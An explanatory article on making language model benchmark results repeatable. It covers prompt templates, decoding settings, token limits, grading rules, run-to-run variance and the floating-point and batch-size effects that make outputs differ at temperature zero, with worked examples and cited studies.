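# How to make language model benchmarks repeatable: fixed decoding, checksums and saved outputs

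## What does it mean to rerun or rescore a benchmark?

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a procedure for scoring a model's answers. Most items come with a reference answer. Some benchmarks contain only text, and others are for multimodal models, which can also read images. Buyers compare scores when choosing a model, developers advertise with them, and officials consult them when considering new rules. People who had no part in the original test therefore often have reason to check the result, sometimes months later.

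Rerunning a benchmark means sending the same items to the model again, under the same settings, and grading the new answers. Rescoring it means grading the model's original answers again, without calling the model. A rerun can show whether the model still performs as reported, while rescoring checks only the grading.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, describe a benchmark as a pipeline of five stages and write the score of a model $m$ as

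$$S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $P$ the prompt, $I$ inference (the model generating its answers), $E$ the extraction and scoring of those answers, and $A$ their aggregation into one number. Each stage uses the output of the one before it. A rerun starts again from $I$, while rescoring starts again from $E$, using the answers already generated. In an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models, changing a single choice in the pipeline could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

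### One chart question, from prompt to score

Suppose a benchmark item consists of a bar chart of a library's monthly loans, a question about how many books the library lent in March, and the reference answer, 250. An evaluation framework, the software that sends items to models and grades their answers, first puts the question into a prompt template, the fixed wording that surrounds every question. For *ChartQA*, a real benchmark of 2,500 chart questions, the template in EvalScope's documentation includes an instruction to end with a line that consists of "ANSWER:" and a single word or number. Other frameworks use different wording, even for the same benchmark. The research group Epoch AI looked at four code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found four different templates.

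The raw output is the model's whole reply, before anyone extracts an answer from it. It might read, "The March bar stops just short of the 250 line, so the library lent about 240." That is a sensible attempt at the chart, but the line with "ANSWER:" is missing. Replies can also break off before the answer, because evaluators cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may write. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. It scored 0.08% with a cap of eight tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024 tokens and everything else unchanged.

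The grader, here a short piece of code, now has to score the sentence. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that this is hard because the same answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising equivalent wordings are the models under test. Most benchmarks settle for simple rules. The grader first extracts an answer from the text. If the rule is to take the last number, the result is 240. In *ChartQA* (2022), Masry and colleagues accept a number within 5% of the reference, so 240, which is 4% off, scores 1. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) allows only 2%, a margin based on how accurately people read such charts, so the same answer would score 0.

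Averaging comes last. If the model gets 2,000 of 2,500 items right, its score is 80%.

### Why the model may answer differently next time

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then picks one token and appends it to the text, repeating until it picks a special end token or reaches the length limit. *Lec 10*, Columbia University's lecture notes on text generation, covers the common ways to pick a token.

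Suppose that after the words "lent about" the model gives 240 a probability of 0.6, 250 a probability of 0.3 and 260 a probability of 0.1. (Real systems may split a number into several tokens.) Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the answer is 240. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about three runs in ten would produce 250. Only 250 passes under the 2% tolerance, so with sampling the item's score depends on the draw.

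Temperature, written $\tau$, reshapes the probabilities before the draw:

$$p_\tau(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{w'} p(w')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the three numbers get about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they get about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches 100%, which is why evaluators usually request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.8$, 260 is excluded, and the probabilities become two thirds for 240 and one third for 250.

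The random draws come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, so a sampled run can in principle come out the same twice if the model computes the same probabilities both times. Often it doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that models behind an API can return different text even at temperature zero, because the load on the server slightly alters the arithmetic. When two tokens are nearly tied, a slight change can switch which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

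### What each kind of check needs

What the evaluator saved determines how much of a run someone can check later. For the chart item, the file might contain the verdict "correct", the extracted answer "240", or the full sentence.

If only the verdict on each answer was saved, a checker can do no more than recompute averages. This catches arithmetic errors and allows other summaries, such as separate averages for the human-written and machine-generated questions in ChartQA. It can also expose a misleading denominator. On one task in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, Google's Gemma-4 answered 1,000 questions, but the grader could read only two of the answers, both of which were right. The benchmark's code left the unreadable answers out of the count and reported 100%, whereas the score over all 1,000 questions is 0.2%. A checker can find this only if the file still lists the 998 failures.

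A column of verdicts cannot show whether the verdicts were right. For that, someone has to rescore, and the chart item shows how much the result can depend on the grader. These are the verdicts on the one saved sentence under four combinations of rules, where an answer that the grader cannot find counts as wrong:

| Extraction rule | Extracted answer | Tolerance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number in the text | 240 | 5% | correct |
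| Last number in the text | 240 | 2% | wrong |
| Whatever follows "ANSWER:" | none | 5% | wrong |
| First number in the text | 250 | 5% | correct |

A saved "240" and the reference are enough to try a new tolerance, but trying a new extraction rule requires the whole sentence. The new rule may also introduce errors, as when the first-number rule gives the model credit for 250, which it mentioned only as a line on the chart.

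Such differences add up over a whole benchmark. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to the mathematics problems and applied three extraction rules to it, which gave scores of 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%. The lowest score came from a loose rule that sometimes picked up a number from the middle of a calculation.

*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) describes a grading error in MMAD, a benchmark of industrial inspection images. Asked whether a part was defective, with "Yes" and "No" as the options, a model replied that the object was a nail. The official grader could not find an option in the reply, so it chose the one with the closest spelling, "Yes", and marked the item correct. Someone who saw only the verdict or the extracted "Yes" would not notice the error. Across the benchmark, replacing this fallback with a rule that marks unreadable replies wrong lowered the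 scores of two models by 21 and 22 points. The scores of three others did not change because they had answered with clean option letters.

Evaluation frameworks can separate generation from grading. *Scoring Workflow*, in UK AISI's documentation for the Inspect framework, describes a command that applies a new grader to a saved log and by default keeps the old scores alongside the new ones. The lm-evaluation-harness, which Biderman and colleagues maintain, has an option to save each output so that it can be graded again later.

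Rescoring cannot fix problems that arose when the model generated its outputs. No grader can recover an answer that the eight-token cap cut off, and old outputs cannot show what the model would have done with a different prompt. Both cases require a rerun, which needs the chart image, the template, the decoding settings and, above all, the model. The model may be the first of these to become unavailable. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested eight open model variants through online endpoints, and four of the endpoints disappeared within ten weeks. Nobody can now repeat the study as designed, but researchers can still reanalyze the 293 raw outputs that Sarkar saved.

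### How closely the results should agree

Whether a rerun with slightly different numbers counts as a failure depends on how "reproducible" is defined. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) surveyed the definitions in use and found that they conflict. Gundersen separates an experiment's outcome (what the system produced), the analysis of it (such as an error rate) and the interpretation (the conclusion people draw). For a benchmark, the corresponding standards are identical text, the same score within a stated error, and the same ranking or conclusion.

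Identical text is the strictest standard. If the second reply to the chart item ends "roughly 240", the rerun has failed, even though the grader would score both replies the same. Verma reserves this standard for jobs where the exact sequence of tokens matters, such as tracing a software bug or a forensic audit. He warns that even a long list of controls on software, hardware and server load does not guarantee identical text.

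A score can stay nearly the same while much of the text changes. Verma compared runs with and without prefix caching, a common speed-up that reuses earlier computation when prompts begin the same way, and found that 34% to 47% of the replies differed. Average accuracy on the mathematics problems barely changed because, although 1.1% to 2.0% of items went from correct to wrong, about as many went from wrong to correct. These changes are harmless if you only need the average, but not if you rely on particular answers.

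Requiring a rerun to get the same score means little without a stated margin of error. When Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated a single implementation. So a rerun that scores 76% when the original scored 79% is not evidence of a mistake.

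Rescoring should be held to a stricter standard than rerunning. The outputs are fixed, so an unchanged grader that is ordinary code should give the same verdicts every time, and any difference has a cause that someone can find. Hasan and Lwowski graded their saved outputs with both MMAD's official code and their own version of it. The results agreed to four decimal places for four of five models and differed by 0.2 points for the fifth, because one program used the first option letter it found in a reply and the other used the last. On a reasoning model, the same detail changed the score by 9.5 points.

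Rankings can stay the same when scores change if all the models move together, but a small change can reverse the order of two models with close scores. Biderman and colleagues reproduce two plots of GPQA results for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, one from a single run and one with 95% confidence intervals from ten runs, and the two lead to very different conclusions about which models are better. Changes to the pipeline can affect rankings more than chance does. When Berriche and colleagues evaluated their ten models with one standardised procedure, nine moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark.

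Most people consult a benchmark to learn which model is better, or whether a model is good enough for some purpose. They need that conclusion to hold, which they can judge by looking at the scores together with their errors. If the gap between two models is much larger than the error, a faithful rerun should put them in the same order. If the gap is smaller than the error, the benchmark did not separate the models, and a rerun could reverse their order.

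## Which generation settings should be fixed, and is one run enough?

A rerun is a fair check only if it repeats the original settings, and evaluators of similar models often choose very different ones. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind the published scores of 21 open reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and the number of runs behind each score from 1 to 64.

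### The settings and what they do

| Setting | How it changes the output |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Makes the draws more or less random; zero requests greedy decoding |
| Top-p | Removes the least probable tokens before each draw |
| Top-k | Limits the draw to the *k* most probable tokens |
| Seed | Determines which tokens the random draws select |
| Token limit | Ends the reply after a set number of tokens, finished or not |
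| Stop sequences | End the reply where a given string first appears |
| Reasoning effort | Raises or lowers the amount of working a reasoning model does before it answers |
| Examples in the prompt | Give the model solved questions to imitate, which affects both the form and the content of its reply |
| Chat template | Arranges the messages into the text that the model reads, and may add words of its own |
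| System prompt | Places instructions or background ahead of the question |

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* and UK AISI's *Options*, which covers the Inspect framework, define most of these settings. On the chart item, where 240, 250 and 260 had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a top-k of 2 would leave only 240 and 250. A careless stop sequence can do more harm. For example, a line break would end the reply after its first line, so the line with "ANSWER:" would never appear.

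When an evaluator leaves a setting blank, the software fills in a default. The four libraries that Epoch AI compared had default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. In Inspect, the default token limit depends on the model, and the default reasoning effort depends on the model and its provider. Evaluators therefore need to record the values used, including the defaults.

Some models do not accept the settings an evaluator requests. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a test that requested greedy decoding from every model. It lists 33 models that reject or ignore the temperature setting and another 25 that do not accept a seed. The researchers kept the 33 in their results but flagged them so anyone who needs fixed decoding can exclude them. A setting can also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI found that one hosting company did not receive the requested reasoning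 effort for gpt-oss, and the model's score there was the same at all three levels.

A seed has no effect under greedy decoding, which makes no random draws. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports three runs at temperature zero with seeds 42, 2024 and 2025, and explains that the seeds are only labels. Readers who see "three seeds" in a results table should check the temperature before assuming the runs sampled different answers.

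### The prompt exactly as sent

The chat template adds markers to the question and any instructions and examples, which evaluators usually think of as the whole prompt. These markers show where the system prompt, the user's message and the reply begin. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions scored lower without their template.

Templates can also insert text that the evaluator never wrote. The default templates of the open models Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS add the current date above the system prompt, so the same request produces different prompts on different days. To measure the effect on benchmark scores, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026, *Dating the Model*) ran nine models on six datasets with every date from 1 January to 31 December 2024 in the system prompt, changing nothing else. They also had a language model check the questions, and it found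 none whose answer depended on the date.

The gap between a model's scores on its worst and best dates averaged 2.5 points on three multiple-choice benchmarks, 4.8 on a programming benchmark and 7.8 on school mathematics, where the largest gap was 14.4. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the top two models swapped places between 26 and 27 June. No date was consistently better than the others, so evaluators cannot avoid this variation by agreeing on a good date for testing.

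The worst-to-best gap compares the two most extreme dates in a year, and two dates picked at random would usually differ by much less. For the smaller Llama model on MMLU, the gap was 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across dates was only about half a point. That was still slightly more than the model's scores varied with GPU type or the number of questions processed together. On the mathematics and programming tasks, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sampled answers with a fixed seed. Changing the date in the prompt changes the token probabilities, so the same seed can select different tokens. Part of the larger gap on these tasks is therefore probably ordinary sampling variation, which a fixed seed hides as long as the prompt stays the same.

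Evaluators can edit the template of a model they run themselves, but not text that a provider adds on its own servers. Qwen3's template contains no date, yet the model correctly named the day when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called it through the service OpenRouter with an empty system prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also receives the date from the server. Over one week in December 2025, its accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA varied by up to 4 points at temperature zero, although two runs on the same day always gave the same score.

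Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template where possible, and otherwise fixing and reporting it. To find such insertions, an evaluator has to save the final text after the template has been applied, because a file that stores only the separate question and system prompt would not contain the date. If the provider adds the date where the evaluator can't see it, the evaluator can at least record the day of each request.

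### When the token limit cuts off an answer

Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. If a model reaches the token limit first, the grader finds no final answer and marks the item wrong, even if the model would have solved it with a higher limit.

Even token limits that look generous can cause this. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, and dropped the hosting companies that allowed too few. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three reasoning models with a range of limits and found that low limits reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions. Even with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, replies that came close to it were almost always wrong.

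Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer replies were more often wrong, even among those that finished. An evaluator therefore has to record why each reply ended to separate unfinished answers from mistaken ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* did not record how often each model hit the limit, so readers cannot tell how many of the failures were unfinished answers.

A cut-off reply can even be marked correct by accident. For example, the reply to the chart item might stop after "The March bar stops just short of the 250 line, so the library lent about". A grader that takes the last number would extract 250, the reference answer.

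Raising the token limit solves most of these problems, but some replies would never end. Epoch AI occasionally saw a model repeat part of its answer until it ran out of tokens. Google Cloud suggests raising the temperature to at least 0.1 when this happens, which means giving up greedy decoding.

### Can the settings change which model wins?

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested whether models kept the same ranking when several settings varied together. It used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat) and five benchmarks covering truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and needless refusals. It combined four prompt templates, three decoding settings (greedy, and sampling at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7), three numbers of examples (0, 3 and 5) and two scoring methods. One scoring method reads a label from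 the model's generated text. The other, used only with greedy decoding, picks the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

This gives 48 combinations for each of four benchmarks. The fifth, CrowS-Pairs, allows only the second scoring method and has 12. With three models, the total is 612 configurations. Each score from sampled answers is an average over five seeds.

For every pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the combinations in which each model came out ahead. They divided the smaller count by the total number of combinations to get a flip rate. A rate of 0% means no combination reversed the usual order, and 50% means each model came out ahead in half of them.

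| Benchmark | Combinations | Flip rate of the least stable pair | Orders of the three models that occurred (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 combinations ranked one pair of models differently from the majority. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, an evaluator could produce any ranking of the three models by choosing the settings.

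Some of this instability comes from mixing the two scoring methods, which measure different things. With written answers alone, the flip rate on TruthfulQA fell to 36.1%, and with the other method alone no pair changed places. Unusual settings explain less of it. When Li and colleagues left out the step-by-step prompt and the sampling at 0.7, the flip rate on TruthfulQA was still 40.7% and XSTest still produced five of the six orders, although the reversals on CrowS-Pairs disappeared. The flip rate also doesn't account for the size of the gap between two models, so models that are nearly tied will have high flip rates even if the settings barely affect their scores.

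Li and colleagues limit their claims to the three small models they tested, which were compressed to fit on consumer hardware, and to a single sample of at most 295 items from each benchmark. They chose the settings by hand from published practice and do not present them as typical of what evaluators use. The results show that reasonable settings can reverse rankings, but not how often this would happen to published rankings or whether larger models are equally sensitive.

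A separate test ran the Qwen model through lm-evaluation-harness, Inspect and Stanford's HELM framework with the same nominal settings: greedy decoding, no examples in the prompt and 300 items. Scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The frameworks scored different things under the same benchmark name. On TruthfulQA, for instance, lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, while Inspect compared those of the option letters. A rerun therefore needs the exact task code as well as the settings.

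### How much a score varies from run to run

Even with every setting fixed, sampled answers differ between runs. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gets item $i$ right on one attempt. An attempt scores 1 or 0, and its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. This is zero for an item that the model always or never gets right, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the chances are even. If an evaluator runs $n$ items $K$ times each and averages all the scores, the variance of the mean accuracy is

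$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean accuracy}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nK}$$

The formula follows from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the items as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The first term reflects chance in which questions were sampled, since another sample might have been easier or harder. The second reflects random variation in the model's answers to the same question. More runs reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both.

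A rerun uses the same items, so an unusually easy selection raises both scores equally. The difference between the two scores therefore depends only on the second term.

If a benchmark has $n = 30$ and an average $p_i(1-p_i)$ of 0.10, the standard deviation of a single run's score is $\sqrt{0.10/30}$, or about 5.8 percentage points. Averaging 4 runs reduces it to 2.9 points, and averaging 16 reduces it to 1.4. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 8 points, so a score of 35% on the first run and 25% on the second could be due to chance alone.

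Even with sixteen runs, the benchmark is an imprecise measure of mathematical ability. If the model's mean accuracy is 30%, the total variance of a single attempt is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, which leaves 0.11 for $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$. The first term alone gives a standard deviation of 6.1 points, however many runs there are. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider range of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone checking a rerun needs the error for benchmark accuracy, while a buyer with different questions in mind needs the larger error for generalized accuracy.

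Measurements on real models are close to the example. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24 with ten seeds and got a mean of 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.3 points. In a larger test of nine models with 20 seeds each, they describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably a range between seeds rather than a standard deviation, because the formula gives at most about 9 points for a single run of 30 problems, and no AIME'24 standard deviation in their main results exceeds 8.9.

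Variation on this scale can hide the effect of a new training method. The OpenRS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics benchmarks, but when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the OpenRS models, they found no significant improvement over the base model. DeepScaleR, another model built on the same base, did improve. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks as small as AIME'24.

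For a large benchmark of short questions, one run may be enough. With the same average $p_i(1-p_i)$ of 0.10, the 2,500 questions of ChartQA would give a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Agents need more caution because they work through a task in many steps, and an early difference can change the rest of the attempt. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings, so a reported improvement of two or three points from single runs may be chance. Scores on individual tasks can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

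An evaluator who has several runs can estimate the rerun error much more precisely from the results for each item than from the spread of the total scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs of 100 items and found that the estimate based on totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on items.

Results for each question also help when comparing two models. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so comparing them question by question removes much of the variation in scores caused by question difficulty. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, two models must typically differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable when each is run once and has its own error bar. Comparing them question by question and averaging over repeated runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

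### Greedy decoding or repeated sampling

Greedy decoding needs only one run, which takes a sixteenth of the compute of 16 runs. Two evaluators do not have to agree on a seed or a number of runs, and they can compare their outputs item by item. If an answer has changed, something in the setup or the arithmetic has changed, whereas a sampled answer may differ by chance. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* gives another reason to use greedy decoding. Its task has exactly one correct answer, so sampling would add variation but no information.

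The main drawback of a single greedy run is that it follows only one path through each problem. An item that the model would solve in 55% of sampled attempts can look the same as one it would always solve. Repeated sampling shows the difference. In one setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the coding model DeepSWE solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. They estimate that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once, but only 15.5% every time.

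Greedy decoding is also often not how models are meant to be used. DeepSeek evaluated its small reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, and Google Cloud recommends starting at 1.0. The choice can change the score considerably. In one setup, DeepSWE solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. For the model Devstral-2, however, Bjarnason and colleagues found no significant difference between temperatures of 0.2 and zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues generally measured higher accuracy at higher temperatures, but also more variation between runs. They advise evaluators to find the best settings for each model and then keep them fixed across benchmarks. This gives each model a fair chance, but evaluators must record the settings for each one separately.

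Miller argues that lowering the temperature just to get a steadier score is a mistake. In his example, a model takes a true/false test, and its chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With greedy decoding, the model always answers correctly where its chance was above one half and always fails where it was below. This removes the second term of the variance formula but triples $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run has the same total variance as before, and further runs can no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding. The total variation was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 more of it came from differences between questions.

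The number of runs needed depends on which error matters. For a rerun on the same questions, only the variance from random sampling matters, and in the 30-item example, getting the standard deviation below 2 points requires nine runs. For conclusions about similar questions, Miller suggests adding runs until the sampling variance is small compared with the variance from the choice of questions. In an example where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Epoch AI says that evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs on GPQA-Diamond. Inspect runs each item once by default.

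*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends repeated sampling when there is enough compute, and reporting the mean accuracy, average answer length and error bars. When there is only enough compute for one greedy run, it recommends 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit, because one model's greedy accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9 points across different hardware and batch settings.

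## Why do outputs differ at temperature zero, and can this be prevented?

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so a model should give the same reply to the same prompt every time. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

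All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later.

The prompt, the model and the settings were the same throughout. The differences began as rounding errors, and they grew in several steps.

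### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. This covers an enormous range of sizes, but adding a small number to a large one can lose some or all of the small one:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

The two calculations should give the same answer. But 0.1 is far too small to change the stored value of $10^{20}$, so it disappears if the computer adds it to $10^{20}$ first.

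Most of a language model's computation consists of long sums, and a graphics processor (GPU) can divide the additions among its cores in many ways. Suppose a number format keeps three significant digits, and the numbers to add are 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, whose exact sum is 101.2. Adding from left to right gives 100.4 at each step, which rounds to 100, so the total is 100. If two cores each add half of the numbers, one gets 100 and the other gets 0.8, and the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

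Rounding errors are larger in number formats that keep fewer digits. Evaluators commonly run models in BF16, a 16-bit format that has only 128 values from 1 up to 2. FP16, another 16-bit format, has 1,024 values in that range, and the 32-bit format FP32 has about 8.4 million.

### How server load changes the order

A GPU carries out each operation with a kernel, a small program that divides the work among many cores. Thinking Machines argues that the kernels used to generate text almost always combine the cores' partial results in a fixed order. When the company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. It therefore disputes the popular explanation that outputs vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds up their results as they arrive.

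The server processes requests in groups to make better use of the GPU, and the number of requests in each group, called the batch size, varies. Many kernels divide the work differently for small and large batches. In a large batch, each core can do whole sums by itself. A small batch may have fewer sums than cores, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores to keep them busy. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding.

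Such kernels lack batch invariance, meaning that the result for one request depends on how many others the server is handling. Other users' traffic affects the rounding, though no text passes between requests. API users cannot see or control that traffic. Evaluators who run a model themselves can have the same problem, because their software may group the benchmark items differently on each run.

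### How a rounding error becomes a different reply

A rounding error changes the choice of token only if the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Yuan and colleagues compare two greedy runs in BF16. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it chose "have" instead and continued from a different text.

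In the earlier chart item, 240 was twice as probable as 250, so rounding is very unlikely to change which number the model writes. If the probabilities were 45.1% and 44.9%, the load on the server could change the number, and therefore whether the answer falls within the 2% tolerance.

Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured how often such flips happen in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, running in BF16 on a single GPU. They first generated baseline replies of up to 128 tokens to school mathematics and science questions, processing one prompt and one token at a time. Repeating this exactly changed none of 60 replies. Processing four prompts together changed 104 of 150. Padding each prompt to a standard length changed 102 of 150, although the padding carries no information. Speculative decoding, a speed-up in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them in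 one pass, changed 90 of 150.

In all 296 changed replies, the first difference came where the most probable token was at most about one and a half times as probable as the runner-up. About 11% of token positions were that close, so a longer reply has more chances to change. With speculative decoding, 32% of the replies had changed by token 64 and 60% by token 128. Reasoning models write far longer replies than this, and Yuan and colleagues found that these models' most probable tokens are often almost tied.

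### How many scores change between reruns?

A changed reply affects a benchmark score only if the grader's verdict changes too. Two studies counted changed verdicts under greedy decoding. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, ran four models twice on 6,596 questions, made by wording 902 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark in several ways. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran models many times on the same 600 items while the load on their servers varied, and report the largest difference between any two runs.

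| Source | Model | Task | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | GPT-4.1-Mini | School mathematics | 1.2% |
| Faghih and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | School mathematics | 1.7% |
| Faghih and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | School mathematics | 2.2% |
| Faghih and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | School mathematics | 2.3% |
| Hu and Tang | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Sorting questions by type | up to 0.7% |
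| Hu and Tang | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Sorting bank customers' messages | up to 1.2% |
| Hu and Tang | Qwen2.5-7B | Sorting questions by type | up to 1.5% |
| Hu and Tang | Qwen2.5-1.5B | School mathematics | up to 9.8% |

The 9.8% is not directly comparable with the figures from Faghih and colleagues, because it is the worst of many pairs of runs. The model was also weak, solving only about 62% of the problems, and a weak model probably has more borderline problems. Answer length mattered too, since the mathematics answers could run to 320 tokens and the sorting answers to only 48.

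The changes went in both directions about equally often in the test by Faghih and colleagues, so accuracy did not shift systematically. Verma's test of prefix caching showed the same pattern. If a share $f$ of the verdicts on $n$ items changes, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{f/n}$$

The formula gives 1.3 percentage points for 600 items with 9.8% of verdicts changing. The accuracies Hu and Tang measured on the mathematics problems ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. Even when they sent all the items in one batch, three times in a row, the scores were 62.3%, 63.7% and 63.3%. The formula gives 0.4 points if 2% of verdicts change on the 1,319 problems of the standard GSM8K test, and 5.8 points if 10% change on a benchmark of 30 problems.

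Differences between runs at temperature zero usually have an effect that is small compared with the score gaps people care about when a benchmark is large and its answers are short, but they can change which model scores higher when the benchmark is small and its answers are long.

### Fixing the order of every sum

One remedy is to rewrite the kernels so that they add the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines identified three operations that need this change because they combine many numbers into one. Operations that treat each number separately can stay as they are.

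RMSNorm rescales the numbers that represent a token by their root mean square, which requires summing their squares. Normally one core handles each token, and the kernel splits a token's sum across cores only when there are too few tokens to occupy them all. The simplest fix is never to split the sums. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

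Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computation. Kernels divide the resulting matrix into rectangular tiles and give each tile to a core. For small batches, they may split the sums within a tile or switch to a different hardware instruction. Either can change the order in which numbers are added. To avoid this, Thinking Machines used a single tile size and a single instruction for every batch. This was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library, and the slowdown was larger for very small batches.

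Attention is the hardest of the three. For each new token, it computes sums over the whole text so far, using intermediate results from earlier tokens that the software keeps in a cache. The order of the additions can depend on how much of the text is already cached. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens. If it handles 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 together, it needs four blocks, so it groups the additions differently. Thinking Machines solved this by writing the new tokens' results into the cache before the attention kernel starts, so the kernel always reads the results in the same layout.

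Long texts cause a further problem because, while the model writes one token at a time, the kernel must split the sum over the earlier text to fill the GPU. Kernels usually choose the number of pieces according to how many cores are free, so they might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 on one occasion and a different number on another. The batch-invariant version instead fixes the size of the pieces, so it splits the same text into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232 however busy the server is.

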